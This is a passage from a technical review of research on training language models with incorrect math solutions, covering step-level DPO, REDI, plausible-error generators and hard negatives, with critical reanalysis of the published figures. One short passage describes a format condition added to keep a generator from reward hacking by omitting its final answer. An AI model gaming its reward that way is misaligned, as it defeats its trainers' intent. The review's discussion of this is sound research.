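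The experiment shows that faulty steps in correct solutions can do harm and that step-level pairs can undo some of it. It doesn't measure how much harm such steps do in ordinary RFT data, because randomly inserted steps are more frequent and more disruptive than those a model writes on its own.

Another variant also used steps from correct responses as rejected examples if those steps had a low chance of success. This lowered the error on MATH at every dataset size. Part of the benefit of step-level DPO may therefore come from locating bad steps, whether or not the full response is correct.

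### When the starting model has memorised its training data

Setlur and colleagues also tested their prediction that step-level DPO stops helping once the starting model has memorised its training solutions. They used an artificial task and GPT-2, a small language model with 125 million parameters.

In the task, the model receives a list of connections between numbered points and has to write the path from a centre to a given end point. In one example, two branches leave the centre, point 8. One runs through 3 and 10 to 1, and the other runs through 17 and 14 to 13. If the end point is 13, the answer is 8, 17, 14, 13. Only the second number is hard to choose, because the model has to trace the path backwards from 13 to pick 17 over 3. After that, it can copy each next point from the list.

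With ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 such graphs, the model learned to copy the easy part and gradually memorised the hard choice for each training graph. Its error on new graphs hardly changed. The researchers then started step-level DPO from three points in this training:

- From updates 60 and 200, before the model had memorised much, the error on new graphs dropped sharply.
- From update 580, step-level DPO had the same test error as continued fine-tuning.

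The researchers call the last outcome "model collapse", although incorrect responses only stopped helping and accuracy did not fall below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

In their main experiments, the researchers generated RFT data from a model that had passed over its training data only twice, although they allowed up to five passes when measuring the accuracy of teacher solutions. A developer who first trains as long as possible on correct solutions, and only then collects incorrect ones, may therefore benefit by much less than the factor of eight.

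### Step-level and whole-response pairs in earlier experiments

Hwang and colleagues had tested step-level pairs a few months earlier, with RFT as the starting point. Their results for DeepSeek-Math show which part of an incorrect response is useful to reject:

| Chosen side | Rejected side | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole correct response | whole incorrect response | 74.83% | 34.92% |
| full correct continuation | first faulty step only | 78.47% | 37.68% |
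| next correct step only | first faulty step only | 75.74% | 35.76% |
| full correct continuation | first faulty step and everything after it | 75.89% | 36.82% |

RFT alone scored 71.42% on GSM8K. Adding ordinary whole-response DPO raised the score by about 3.4 points, and the best step-level version raised it by about 7. On MATH, ordinary DPO raised the RFT model's score only from 34.82% to 34.92%, while the step-level version raised it by almost three points. Training with RFT for longer gave a better MATH score than stopping after one pass and adding ordinary DPO.

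Hwang and colleagues argue that the steps after an error can be sound in themselves, as when a model adds where it should subtract and then reasons correctly from the wrong number. The last row of the table fits this argument, since penalising those later steps lowered scores by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH.

They also ran a smaller comparison with Mistral-7B and 5,800 pairs. RFT scored 63.68% on GSM8K, ordinary DPO 66.64% and step-level DPO 68.46%. When GPT-4 identified the faulty step and wrote the correct continuation, the score was 69.14%, so the model's own search gave most of the benefit of a much stronger judge. With all the available pairs, Mistral-7B scored 70.96% with four continuations per step and 70.05% with 32, so a more thorough search did not help.

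Pang and colleagues introduced iterative reasoning preference optimization in the same month of 2024. Setlur and colleagues list it among the studies in which random pairs gave poor results unless the researchers added a term to the loss. Pang and colleagues added the next-token loss on the correct response.

### Pairs from a stronger reasoning model

The 2024 experiments used short solutions, mostly written by the model being trained. Xu and colleagues instead tested incorrect responses where a small student model learns from the long reasoning of a much stronger teacher. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and their main student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

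They first trained the student on 77,629 correct responses. For 53,175 of these, the dataset also contained an incorrect response to the same problem, and in the second stage they trained the student for one pass over the resulting pairs. A response counted as correct only if both a rule-based checker and a language model accepted it. All others counted as incorrect, so the rejected responses probably include some with right answers.

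The table adds the training times Xu and colleagues give for each stage, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. The average covers five tests, four in mathematics and one that also includes physics.

| Training | Time | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, 3 passes | 8 h | 76.7% | 41.9% |
| Correct responses, 5 passes | 13 h | 80.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 passes, then DPO | 13 h 10 min | 81.3% | 47.2% |
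| 3 passes, then SimPO | 12 h 50 min | 81.1% | 47.2% |
| 3 passes, then REDI with equal weights | 12 h 10 min | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| 3 passes, then REDI with a weight of 0.8 on incorrect responses | 12 h 10 min | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| 5 passes, then REDI with a weight of 0.8 | 17 h 10 min | 83.1% | 49.5% |

REDI raised the three-pass model's average score by 6.4 points, but this overstates the value of the incorrect responses because the three-pass model was not fully trained. Two more passes over the correct responses took slightly longer than one pass of REDI and gained 3.9 points. For about the same training time, REDI gained 2.5 points more than the extra passes did, and DPO and SimPO each gained 1.4 points more. REDI added 3.7 points to the five-pass model, by which stage the benefit of correct responses had levelled off.

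REDI's lead over the other pair methods is less certain. Xu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points for these averages, which accounts for randomness in sampling answers but not for variation between training runs. They tried only two settings for SimPO, compared with seven for REDI and eleven for DPO. They also tuned all three methods on MATH-500, so all three scores on that test are somewhat inflated.

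Unlike Setlur and colleagues, they got a clear gain from pairs of whole responses. One possible reason is that their best DPO run used a $\beta$ of 0.001. When initial step sizes were similar, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 80.9% with this setting and 78.3% with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Training was less stable with a $\beta$ of 0.001, and at the highest of the four learning rates they tried with it, accuracy collapsed after the peak. The two studies also differ in the length and origin of the responses, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

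Xu and colleagues present their final model as evidence of data efficiency. It was trained on about 131,000 responses and slightly outscored DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, which averaged 48.6% after training on 800,000. But the five-pass model had already reached 45.8% with 77,629 correct responses and no incorrect ones, so most of the apparent saving comes from the choice of correct responses or from other differences between the two projects. The study did not test a series of dataset sizes, so its results can't be used to calculate a figure comparable to the earlier factor of eight.

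REDI also helped other students. The average rose from 28.0% to 32.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 62.5% to 65.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### How much weight to put on the incorrect response

Varying REDI's weight on incorrect responses comes close to a direct test of what they contribute, since a weight of 0 would leave only the correct ones. The lowest weight that Xu and colleagues tried was 0.2. With a learning rate of one millionth in every case, accuracy on MATH-500 during training was as follows:

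| Weight on incorrect responses | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | stayed near the starting level |
| 0.5 | peaked at about 79.8% |
| 0.8 | highest peak, without a collapse |
| 1.0 | peaked at about 80.8%, then collapsed |

They attribute the flat result at 0.2 to the model having little left to learn from correct responses. But two further passes over the correct responses, at a learning rate 50 times as high, had raised the score by 3.7 points. A better explanation is that the model can't learn much more from correct responses at such a low learning rate, while the penalties have a large effect even at that rate. On either explanation, the gain at 0.8 comes mainly from the incorrect responses.

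The balance between correct and incorrect responses also mattered more than the size of the penalty. Doubling the learning rate at a weight of 0.5 penalizes incorrect responses more than a weight of 0.8 does at the original rate, but accuracy still peaked lower.

In the best run, the probability of the correct responses fell steadily while accuracy rose, unlike in the runs that collapsed. Likelihood displacement is therefore not always a sign of failure. A correct response of several thousand words is one of a great many acceptable ones, so it can become less likely without the model losing the ability to solve the problem.

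### The same responses under several methods

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, come closer to varying only the training method. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and sampled 32 responses to each of 2,069 problems. Of the 66,208 responses, 14,896 were incorrect. RFT used only the correct ones, and the other methods used both kinds.

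Two of those methods, TOPR and BCPG, are new here. TOPR trains on correct responses as RFT does, and also penalises incorrect ones, with a penalty that shrinks as a response becomes less likely. BCPG weights each response by its reward minus the group's average and penalises movement away from the starting model. The tests were two years of AIME, a difficult American school competition, MATH-500, and a programming test.

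| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.58% | 49.58% | 66.09% |
| RFT | 62.92% | 50.75% | 64.64% |
| DPO | 69.83% | 49.00% | 65.83% |
| GRPO without fresh samples | 70.50% | 50.90% | 66.61% |
| TOPR | 69.75% | 52.67% | 67.11% |
| BCPG | 70.50% | 52.00% | 67.44% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that correct responses alone can't improve a model that has already learned from a large set of them. They suspect that the starting model had seen many of these problems during distillation, so RFT replaced what it had learned from DeepSeek-R1 with its own poorer solutions.

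However, the result depends heavily on AIME 2024, an exam with only 30 problems. RFT scored more than seven points below the starting model on that exam, but slightly above it on the other three tests. Without AIME 2024, RFT's average is 0.7 points above DPO's and almost equal to GRPO's. TOPR and BCPG remain about one point ahead of RFT.

RFT also had a maximum learning rate three times as high as the other methods, and batches of 64 instead of 512. If batch size is counted in responses, RFT made about 4,800 updates and the others about 1,000. More and larger updates make a model more likely to forget what it knew, whichever responses it trains on. The comparison therefore supports a benefit of about one point from incorrect responses under a suitable loss, but does not support ordinary DPO.

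### Fine-tuning on incorrect solutions as if they were correct

All the methods so far make incorrect responses less likely. Some researchers have instead trained on them by ordinary next-token prediction, which makes them more likely. Yang and colleagues took 19,000 problems for which they had both a correct and an incorrect response from DeepSeek-R1, and trained Qwen2.5-14B on one kind or the other:

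| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.00% | 13.33% |
| Trained on incorrect responses | 41.67% | 34.00% |
| Trained on correct responses | 52.75% | 39.42% |

Yang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-14B on wrong solutions, which quadrupled its score on AIME 2024. They say it still trails the Instruct version by 5 to 10%, but their scores show gaps of 11.1 points on the first exam and 5.4 on the second. The Instruct version is also a separate model that its developers had tuned to follow instructions.

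In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that training on incorrect responses can improve performance outside mathematics more than training on correct ones. They trained five student models on equal numbers of correct or incorrect responses from a teacher model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results of training on math problems. The general tests are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of it; and BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

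| Student | Math, trained on correct | Math, trained on incorrect | General, trained on correct | General, trained on incorrect | General, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
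| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

In mathematics, the apparent advantages of both correct and incorrect responses come largely from a single test with 40 problems. Without that test, all five students score higher after training on correct responses, by at most 1.8 points. On the general tests, training on incorrect responses gives scores 10 to 15 points higher than training on correct ones.

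Some of this difference may come from the format of the answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among up to ten options would give about 10%. A score that low suggests that the test marked answers wrong when they were in an unexpected format. On MMLU, the same model fell from 66.5% to 42.0% after training on correct math responses but only to 62.1% after training on incorrect ones, so the incorrect responses did less damage to an existing ability.

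The advantage of incorrect responses was also smaller when the students trained on MMLU questions and were tested on mathematics. It averaged two points, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students did no better with incorrect responses than with correct ones.

Tian and colleagues attribute their results to the variety of errors in incorrect responses. They argue that correct solutions resemble one another, so a model can fit them with shortcuts that work only in mathematics. As support, they report that the training loss fell more gradually on incorrect responses. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the errors into nine types. But it put 2,599 of the 3,660 incorrect math responses (71%) into one type, "Evaluation System", and classed only 195 as logical errors. This is much less variety than the explanation requires. The name "Evaluation System" also suggests a problem with how the answers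 were judged, in which case many of these responses may have contained sound reasoning.

They then used the slow fall in loss to guide training on both kinds of response together. Their method, GLOW, gives more weight to the responses whose loss has fallen least since the previous pass. It improved Qwen2.5-7B's average performance by 2.14% compared with ordinary training on the same mixture.

Xu and colleagues also saw gains outside mathematics after penalising incorrect responses. Their student model's score rose from 28.3% to 35.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 7.1% to 19.9% on a programming test. The baseline was the three-pass model, so additional training may account for part of these gains.

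### Why a wrong solution can teach

A long incorrect response usually contains much correct work. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model is asked for the sum of the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly finds 14 of them, from 105 to 196, but then adds 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, for a total of 2,093. Later it checks the result by adding all 14 numbers and gets the right total, 2,107. But it fails to find the error, returns to the incorrect sum, and eventually gives a wrong answer. Next-token prediction on this response teaches one arithmetic error, but also how to set up the sum and how to check a result by another method.

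To estimate how much correct work incorrect responses contain, Yang and colleagues split those in their fixed dataset into steps and had two models judge whether each step was correct. The steps that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, judged correct contained 55% of the tokens, and those that a process reward model judged correct contained 32%. Only 22% of the tokens were in steps that both models judged correct. These shares are conservative in one respect, because sound reasoning from an earlier mistake counted as incorrect.

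The effect of training on incorrect responses also depends on the starting model. A base model that has never written long reasoning can learn from either correct or incorrect responses to break a problem down, try another approach and check its work. This probably accounts for most of the rise to 41.67% on AIME 2024. Once a model has these habits, as the student of Xu and colleagues did after its first stage, correcting errors is a larger part of what it still has to learn, so making incorrect responses less likely becomes more useful. This would explain why raising the probability of incorrect responses can improve accuracy for one model while lowering it can improve accuracy for another.

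The gain also depends on who wrote the incorrect responses, which in these fine-tuning experiments came from a teacher that reasoned better than the student. A model has much less to gain from training on its own failures, and Setlur and colleagues ruled out plain fine-tuning on them because it would encourage more errors. They did test fine-tuning a model on its own correct and incorrect responses after removing those with the least promising steps. This did better than RFT but worse than step-level DPO, so using the bad steps as rejected examples helped more than discarding them.

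Yang and colleagues combined the two uses within a single response. They kept the full penalty on the faulty steps of an incorrect response and halved it on the steps that both judges had accepted. This raised the average of the four tests from 67.44% with BCPG's uniform penalty to 68.45%, although the method needs two additional models to label the steps. On the two AIME exams, rewarding the accepted steps at half strength instead of penalizing them also gave higher accuracy than the uniform penalty.

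## Experiments that vary which incorrect responses are used

Researchers study which incorrect responses are worth training on by keeping the training method fixed, usually at DPO, and changing the preference pairs. In the most basic experiment, they test whether the rejected response has to be incorrect.

### Right and wrong answers on either side of the pair

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built four sets of preference pairs from the same 3,500 math problems. The reasoning model Nemotron-4B wrote all the responses, and the researchers trained the larger Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO. The table shows average accuracy on seven math tests and on two broader tests, MMLU-Pro and TheoremQA. TheoremQA questions require applying theorems from mathematics, physics and engineering.

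| Chosen | Rejected | Math | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | 73.0% | 57.3% |
| correct | correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.7% |
| incorrect | correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.6% |
| incorrect | incorrect | 71.9% | 57.1% |
| before DPO | | 71.1% | 56.7% |

In math, training on each of the four sets improved the model, even the set that taught it to prefer incorrect responses to correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that correct answers contribute to the gain, but much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning.

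That explanation doesn't fit the reversed pairs well. A model's correct solutions usually contain better reasoning than its incorrect ones, so preferring the incorrect ones should teach worse reasoning too. The pairs with two correct or two incorrect responses are also hard to explain. If the researchers picked the preferred response at random, the chosen and rejected responses have the same average quality in every respect. Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimum then gives the reference model, so training on such pairs should change the model little. The 0.8-point gain from pairs of two incorrect responses may therefore have little to do with their content.

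Chance could produce differences of this size. Two of the seven math tests are AIME exams with 30 problems each. If a model goes from never solving one of those problems to always solving it, the seven-test average rises by almost half a point. The 1.1 points between the best and worst sets therefore correspond to little more than two problems. Lee and colleagues don't report repeating any training runs. For each trained model, they also kept the best-performing version saved shortly before the loss levelled off, which gives the trained models an advantage over the starting model.

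The experiment makes it unlikely that the labels have a large effect under these training settings. But the learning rate was only 5 × 10⁻⁸, which limits how much any set of pairs could change the model.

On the broader tests, scores averaged 0.5 points higher when the rejected response was incorrect, but only 0.1 points higher when the chosen response was correct. This fits the view that DPO works mainly by pushing the model away from rejected responses, although a half-point difference is weak evidence.

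### Pairs from two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from two responses that are both worse than its own, provided that one is better than the other. Lee and colleagues tested this by training Nemotron-8B, which already solves 61.0% of AIME 2024 problems, on pairs of responses from two weaker models, s1-7B (18.5%) and s1-3B (4.8%). They always labeled the s1-7B response as preferred and did not check whether any answers were correct.

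Ordinary fine-tuning on the s1-7B responses lowered Nemotron-8B's accuracy, but DPO on the pairs raised it about as much as DPO on checked pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's correct responses also helped, so contrasting chosen responses with rejected ones was most useful when the chosen ones were poor.

The formula of Pan and colleagues shows how this can work, since it contains only the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions. Suppose that the chosen responses are correct 20% of the time and the rejected ones 5%, and that they differ in no other way. The ratio is then 4 for correct responses and about 0.84 for incorrect ones. With a $\beta$ of 1, a model that starts at 60% accuracy has an optimum of

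$$\frac{0.6 \times 4}{0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 0.84} \approx 88\%$$

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses would instead pull the model towards 20%. Real gains are far smaller than in this ideal case, because the responses differ in much more than correctness and the model trains on a limited number of problems.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and drew the chosen ones from increasingly better models, up to Nemotron-49B. Another language model rated each response from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses in "step coherence" (whether each step follows from the previous one) grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. Accuracy rose steadily in science and programming but barely changed in math. The researchers attribute the rise to the wider gap, but the improvement in the chosen responses themselves could explain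 it equally well.

They also looked for the most useful pairs within one set of 16,500, with chosen responses from s1-32B and rejected ones from s1-3B. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in any one aspect gave accuracies within 0.65 points of the full set's 60% on the harder math tests. They found step coherence the most reliable criterion. But they report no comparison with 5,000 random pairs, so the result may only show that 5,000 pairs are enough. Step coherence is also hard to distinguish from strategy coherence, which rates the overall plan, because the two criteria shared 87.1% of their top 1,000 pairs.

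### Errors that look convincing

Selecting the widest gap in reasoning quality favours rejected responses with obviously poor reasoning. Di and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained a model to write incorrect solutions that look as good as correct ones. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran GRPO for 200 updates with this reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{RM}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{CoT}} & \text{proper format, wrong answer} \\ 0.5\,r_{\text{CoT}} & \text{proper format, right answer} \\ -1 & \text{improper format} \end{cases}$$

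Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from their reward model, rounded to one of 11 levels and rescaled to the range 0 to 1. For $r_{\text{CoT}}$, another language model gives the reasoning up to 3 points on each of four criteria, and the total is divided by 12. Any properly formatted wrong solution earns more than any correct one. For example, a wrong solution with the top reward-model score and 10 of the 12 points earns 1.92, while a flawless correct solution earns 0.5.

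The format condition prevents reward hacking. Without it, the generator could produce a response that counts as wrong by leaving out the final answer. To meet the condition, a response must put an answer in the expected place, and a judge model must confirm that the response contains actual calculations.

Di and colleagues then trained three models with standard GRPO, followed by DPO. The chosen responses were each model's own correct solutions. The rejected responses were incorrect solutions from ordinary sampling, from a generator guided by a language-model judge, or from the generator described above. In another variant, they fine-tuned the models on incorrect solutions by next-token prediction, as Tian and colleagues had done. The table gives the published averages over five math tests and two science tests.

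| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| then fine-tuning on incorrect solutions | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |
| then DPO, ordinary errors | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| then DPO, judge-guided errors | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| then DPO, plausible errors | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Plausible errors gave the best average for all three models and were the only kind of error that improved on GRPO in every model. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but the improvement is much smaller. In the table, 2.03 is the difference between 39.89 and 37.86, and 37.86 is the score after fine-tuning on incorrect solutions. Compared with GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.46 points. The averages are also too low, because each is the sum of seven scores divided by eight. Dividing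 by seven raises the gain to 0.52 points and leaves the order unchanged.

Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy on three of the seven tests, falling from 42.67% to 40.89% on olympiad problems, from 50.48% to 49.28% on AMC (an American school competition), and from 39.90% to 36.36% on GPQA (a science test). AMC scores fell for all three models. Qwen2.5-7B's largest gain was 4.77 points on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 11.00% to 14.67%, or 11 more correct answers in 300 attempts. Without ARC, the model trained on plausible errors would average slightly less than the one trained with GRPO alone.

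Plausible errors compare more favourably with ordinary errors. On the five math tests, training on plausible errors gave scores that were higher by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.3 for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.1 for Llama. Some of this difference may reflect unstable training with ordinary errors. After training on ordinary errors, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama both scored exactly 21.21% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These identical low scores suggest that the models had stopped giving usable answers, which doesn't necessarily mean that models learn less mathematics from ordinary errors.

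Di and colleagues also ran DPO directly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without GRPO first, and removed parts of the generator's reward one at a time:

| Source of the rejected responses | Math average |
|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 33.28% |
| full reward | 34.53% |
| reward-model score not rounded to levels | 32.34% |
| no reward-model score | 32.32% |
| no format condition | 31.54% |
| no condition that the answer be wrong | 26.99% |

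Only the full reward improved on the starting model. Removing the rounding hurt as much as removing the reward model's scores altogether. The researchers' explanation is that, without rounding, the generator learned to exploit small differences in those scores. They report a similar loss from removing the reasoning rating, but give no figures for that run.

The last row differs from the results of Lee and colleagues. When the generator was not rewarded for wrong answers, it could write good, correct solutions, which DPO then penalised. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points, whereas Nemotron-8B improved slightly even when trained to reject correct responses. A likely reason is that Di and colleagues used a learning rate 200 times as high. Their rejected responses also came from a generator with its own tendencies, so many pairs may have pushed the model in the same wrong direction. Final-answer labels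 can therefore matter a great deal when training changes the model enough.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, looked for convincing errors among existing responses. Their program compared each solution with a reference solution step by step, checked whether successive steps contradicted each other, and used algebra software to distinguish arithmetic slips from wrong formulas. From about 600,000 responses it kept roughly 10,000 pairs. Each rejected response had high model confidence and was close to a correct solution, but had a serious flaw in its logic or structure. The baseline was DPO on randomly drawn pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters.

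| Starting model | Test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | MATH | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| | GSM8K | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| The same, fine-tuned on math solutions | MATH | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| | GSM8K | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | MATH | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| | GSM8K | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

Random pairs lowered accuracy on MATH for all three models, although the paper's text reports a slight gain for the first model. Selected pairs did better than random pairs by 1.6 to 3.0 points in every comparison. These results are averages over three training runs for selected pairs and five for random pairs. The advantage was more consistent than the one Di and colleagues found.

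However, the selected pairs differed from the random ones in more than the rejected response. The program also favoured well-structured solutions as the chosen responses, and the loss gave the most informative pairs up to twice the average weight. That weight increases when the model has low confidence in a response, but the selection rule requires high confidence, so the two partly counteract each other. Lu and colleagues would need to test selection and weighting separately to show how much the difficulty of the errors contributed.

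### Near misses in multiple-choice tests

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, varied the incorrect answers while leaving the correct ones unchanged. They trained two sets of added weights for the language model Mistral-7B, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers, both by ordinary next-token prediction. To answer a multiple-choice question, their system takes each option's log-probability under the model trained on correct answers, subtracts its log-probability under the model trained on incorrect answers, and picks the option with the highest result.

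For example, one question asks which substance is a compound, and the options include "salt water" and "table salt". Suppose the first model slightly prefers the wrong option, giving "salt water" a log-probability of −4.0 and "table salt" −4.2. If the second model's log-probabilities are −2.5 and −4.5, subtracting them from the first model's gives scores of −1.5 and +0.3, and the system correctly picks "table salt".

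On ARC, training on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding the model trained on incorrect answers raised it to 81%. Most of that gain came early, with almost 15 points added between 64 and 128 incorrect answers. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers can't teach much science, so the model must have learned most of the right ones before this training.

They then compared three kinds of incorrect answer. Wrong options for the same question, such as "salt water", gave the best results. Answers to other ARC questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements", helped less, and text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", helped least. Training with the unrelated text still gave about 70% accuracy, which was higher than the accuracy from training on correct answers alone.

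The ranking supports using near-miss negatives, but the gain from unrelated text suggests that part of the benefit comes from the subtraction itself. An option can get a high probability just because it uses common words, and subtracting a second model's log-probability may cancel some of that advantage. The test also favors near misses because the wrong options in the training and test questions come from the same exam and probably share a style.

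Hamdan and Yuret tested their system only on multiple-choice questions because, they say, it can't easily generate text. Their results suggest that near misses help a model recognise wrong answers, but they are only indirect evidence about DPO on math solutions, where the model writes its own solution and has no list of options to compare.

### Similar wording without a plausible error

A rejected response can resemble the chosen one closely and still contain an implausible error, as in the digit-corrupted steps of Lahlou and colleagues. In 2024, they compared these steps with rejected steps from weaker language models. The weaker models' steps had natural wording but also had their digits replaced, because some would otherwise have been correct. All the runs started from Falcon2-11B and used GSM8K training problems:

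| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| none | 54.66% |
| fine-tuning on correct steps | 55.43% |
| then DPO, steps from Gemma-2B | 53.68% |
| then DPO, steps from Llama-7B | 56.10% |
| then DPO, correct steps with random digits | 58.91% |
| the same, with three corrupted versions of each step | 59.29% |

Corrupting digits, the simplest method, worked best. Because the wording stays the same, DPO can separate the chosen and rejected steps only by their numbers. When another model writes the rejected step, DPO can also separate them by style, so the policy can reduce its loss without getting better at arithmetic. Steps from Llama-7B did slightly better than corrupted digits on ARC, which involves little arithmetic.

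*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) describes another method, which keeps most of the wording but aims for more realistic errors. The model edits each step of its own correct solution, changing a few tokens to make the step wrong. DPO then trains on these edited steps together with pairs of complete solutions.

DPO raised accuracy even when the rejected response differed from the correct one only in having random digits, which shows that the rejected response need not be hard to recognise as wrong. The result also lessens the concern that very similar pairs cause likelihood displacement. However, Lahlou and colleagues report only accuracy, so the probability of the correct steps may still have fallen.

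### Better chosen responses or better rejected ones

Experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that the choice of rejected response matters less than the choice of preferred response. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on general requests and used a reward model to rank five responses to each request. Then they varied either the preferred or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. The table shows the results for their larger dataset, UltraFeedback, which has about 41,600 requests. Scores are averaged over three training runs. AlpacaEval 2 tests general conversation.

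| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | worst | 36.5 | 80.4% |
| best | low | 34.5 | 80.8% |
| best | medium | 34.2 | 80.2% |
| best | high | 33.6 | 79.0% |
| high | worst | 30.9 | 79.5% |
| medium | worst | 26.7 | 78.6% |
| low | worst | 25.8 | 79.3% |

In conversation, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9. To separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the quality gap between the two responses, the researchers also kept the chosen responses fixed and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap this way added 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

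The imbalance disappears on GSM8K, the only math test. Scores varied by 1.8 points whether the chosen or the rejected response changed. On the smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, both ranges were 0.9 points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that chosen responses matter more for conversation, but doesn't support it for mathematics. It also provides little evidence about training on math problems, since the requests were general and no answer checker labelled the responses.

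Pan and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on the best responses with DPO that used the same responses as chosen and drew rejected ones from the current model. On UltraFeedback, fine-tuning scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.5% on GSM8K, while DPO scored 37.6 and 79.7%. The small difference fits their theorem that rejected responses add almost nothing if nobody checks them.

A correct and helpful reply to a general request can almost always be made more helpful, but a math solution that the checker has accepted leaves less to improve, unless it is a false positive or badly written. Di and colleagues took every chosen response from the model's own correct solutions, so the rejected responses were the main thing left to vary. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Pan and colleagues.

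Studies may disagree about how wide the quality gap should be because they labeled pairs differently. Lee and colleagues preferred one model's responses to another's without checking the answers, so many of their pairs may have had the worse response marked as chosen. Selecting pairs with a wide gap in judged quality removes many of these mistakes. An answer checker makes this selection less necessary, because a solution with a known wrong answer is safe to reject even if it is convincing.

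The model's size and strength may also matter. Training on convincing errors had the largest advantage over training on ordinary ones in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and a smaller advantage in Qwen2.5-7B. This may be because stronger models have fewer mistakes left that a few thousand pairs can correct, but the training methods and tests also differed.

### Who wrote the rejected response, and how long it is

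The difficulty of an incorrect response often changes along with its source. In the work of Di and colleagues, a specialised generator produced the plausible errors, while the model being trained produced the chosen responses. A language model classified the ordinary errors mostly as faulty logic, and the plausible ones mostly as wrong facts or misapplied theorems. Any of these differences in difficulty, source or type could explain an advantage for the plausible errors.

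A result from Pan and colleagues suggests that the source of rejected responses matters apart from their quality. They replaced a tenth of their offline data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, and kept the average quality of the chosen responses the same. With high-quality chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K accuracy from 80.8% to 82.2%. The AlpacaEval 2 gain was larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected responses. With low-quality chosen responses, the same replacement added only 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.7 on GSM8K.

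This is evidence for using the model's own errors, since it is likely to repeat them. But pairs from s1-7B and s1-3B also helped Nemotron-8B, so the model's own errors aren't necessary. A direct test would compare errors that are equally hard to recognise but come from different models.

Response length can also confound these experiments. DPO uses the log-probability of the whole response, so a longer response contributes more terms to the update. If correct solutions are usually shorter than incorrect ones, DPO may teach the model to write less as well as to avoid errors. *ChainPrune* (2026) examines pairs whose chosen response is shorter, and reports that training on them with DPO or SimPO reduced reasoning performance. In one of its examples, both responses apply the same mathematical transformations, so the preference for the shorter one does not reward better mathematics.

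Random digits avoid this problem because the corrupted step has the same number of characters as the original. A similar experiment with realistic errors would insert mistakes that the model actually makes into correct solutions, keeping the length and wording nearly constant. Comparing easy and subtle mistakes in this set would measure the effect of difficulty much more directly than comparing responses from two different generators.

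## Experiments with fresh samples: correct-only training against full reinforcement learning

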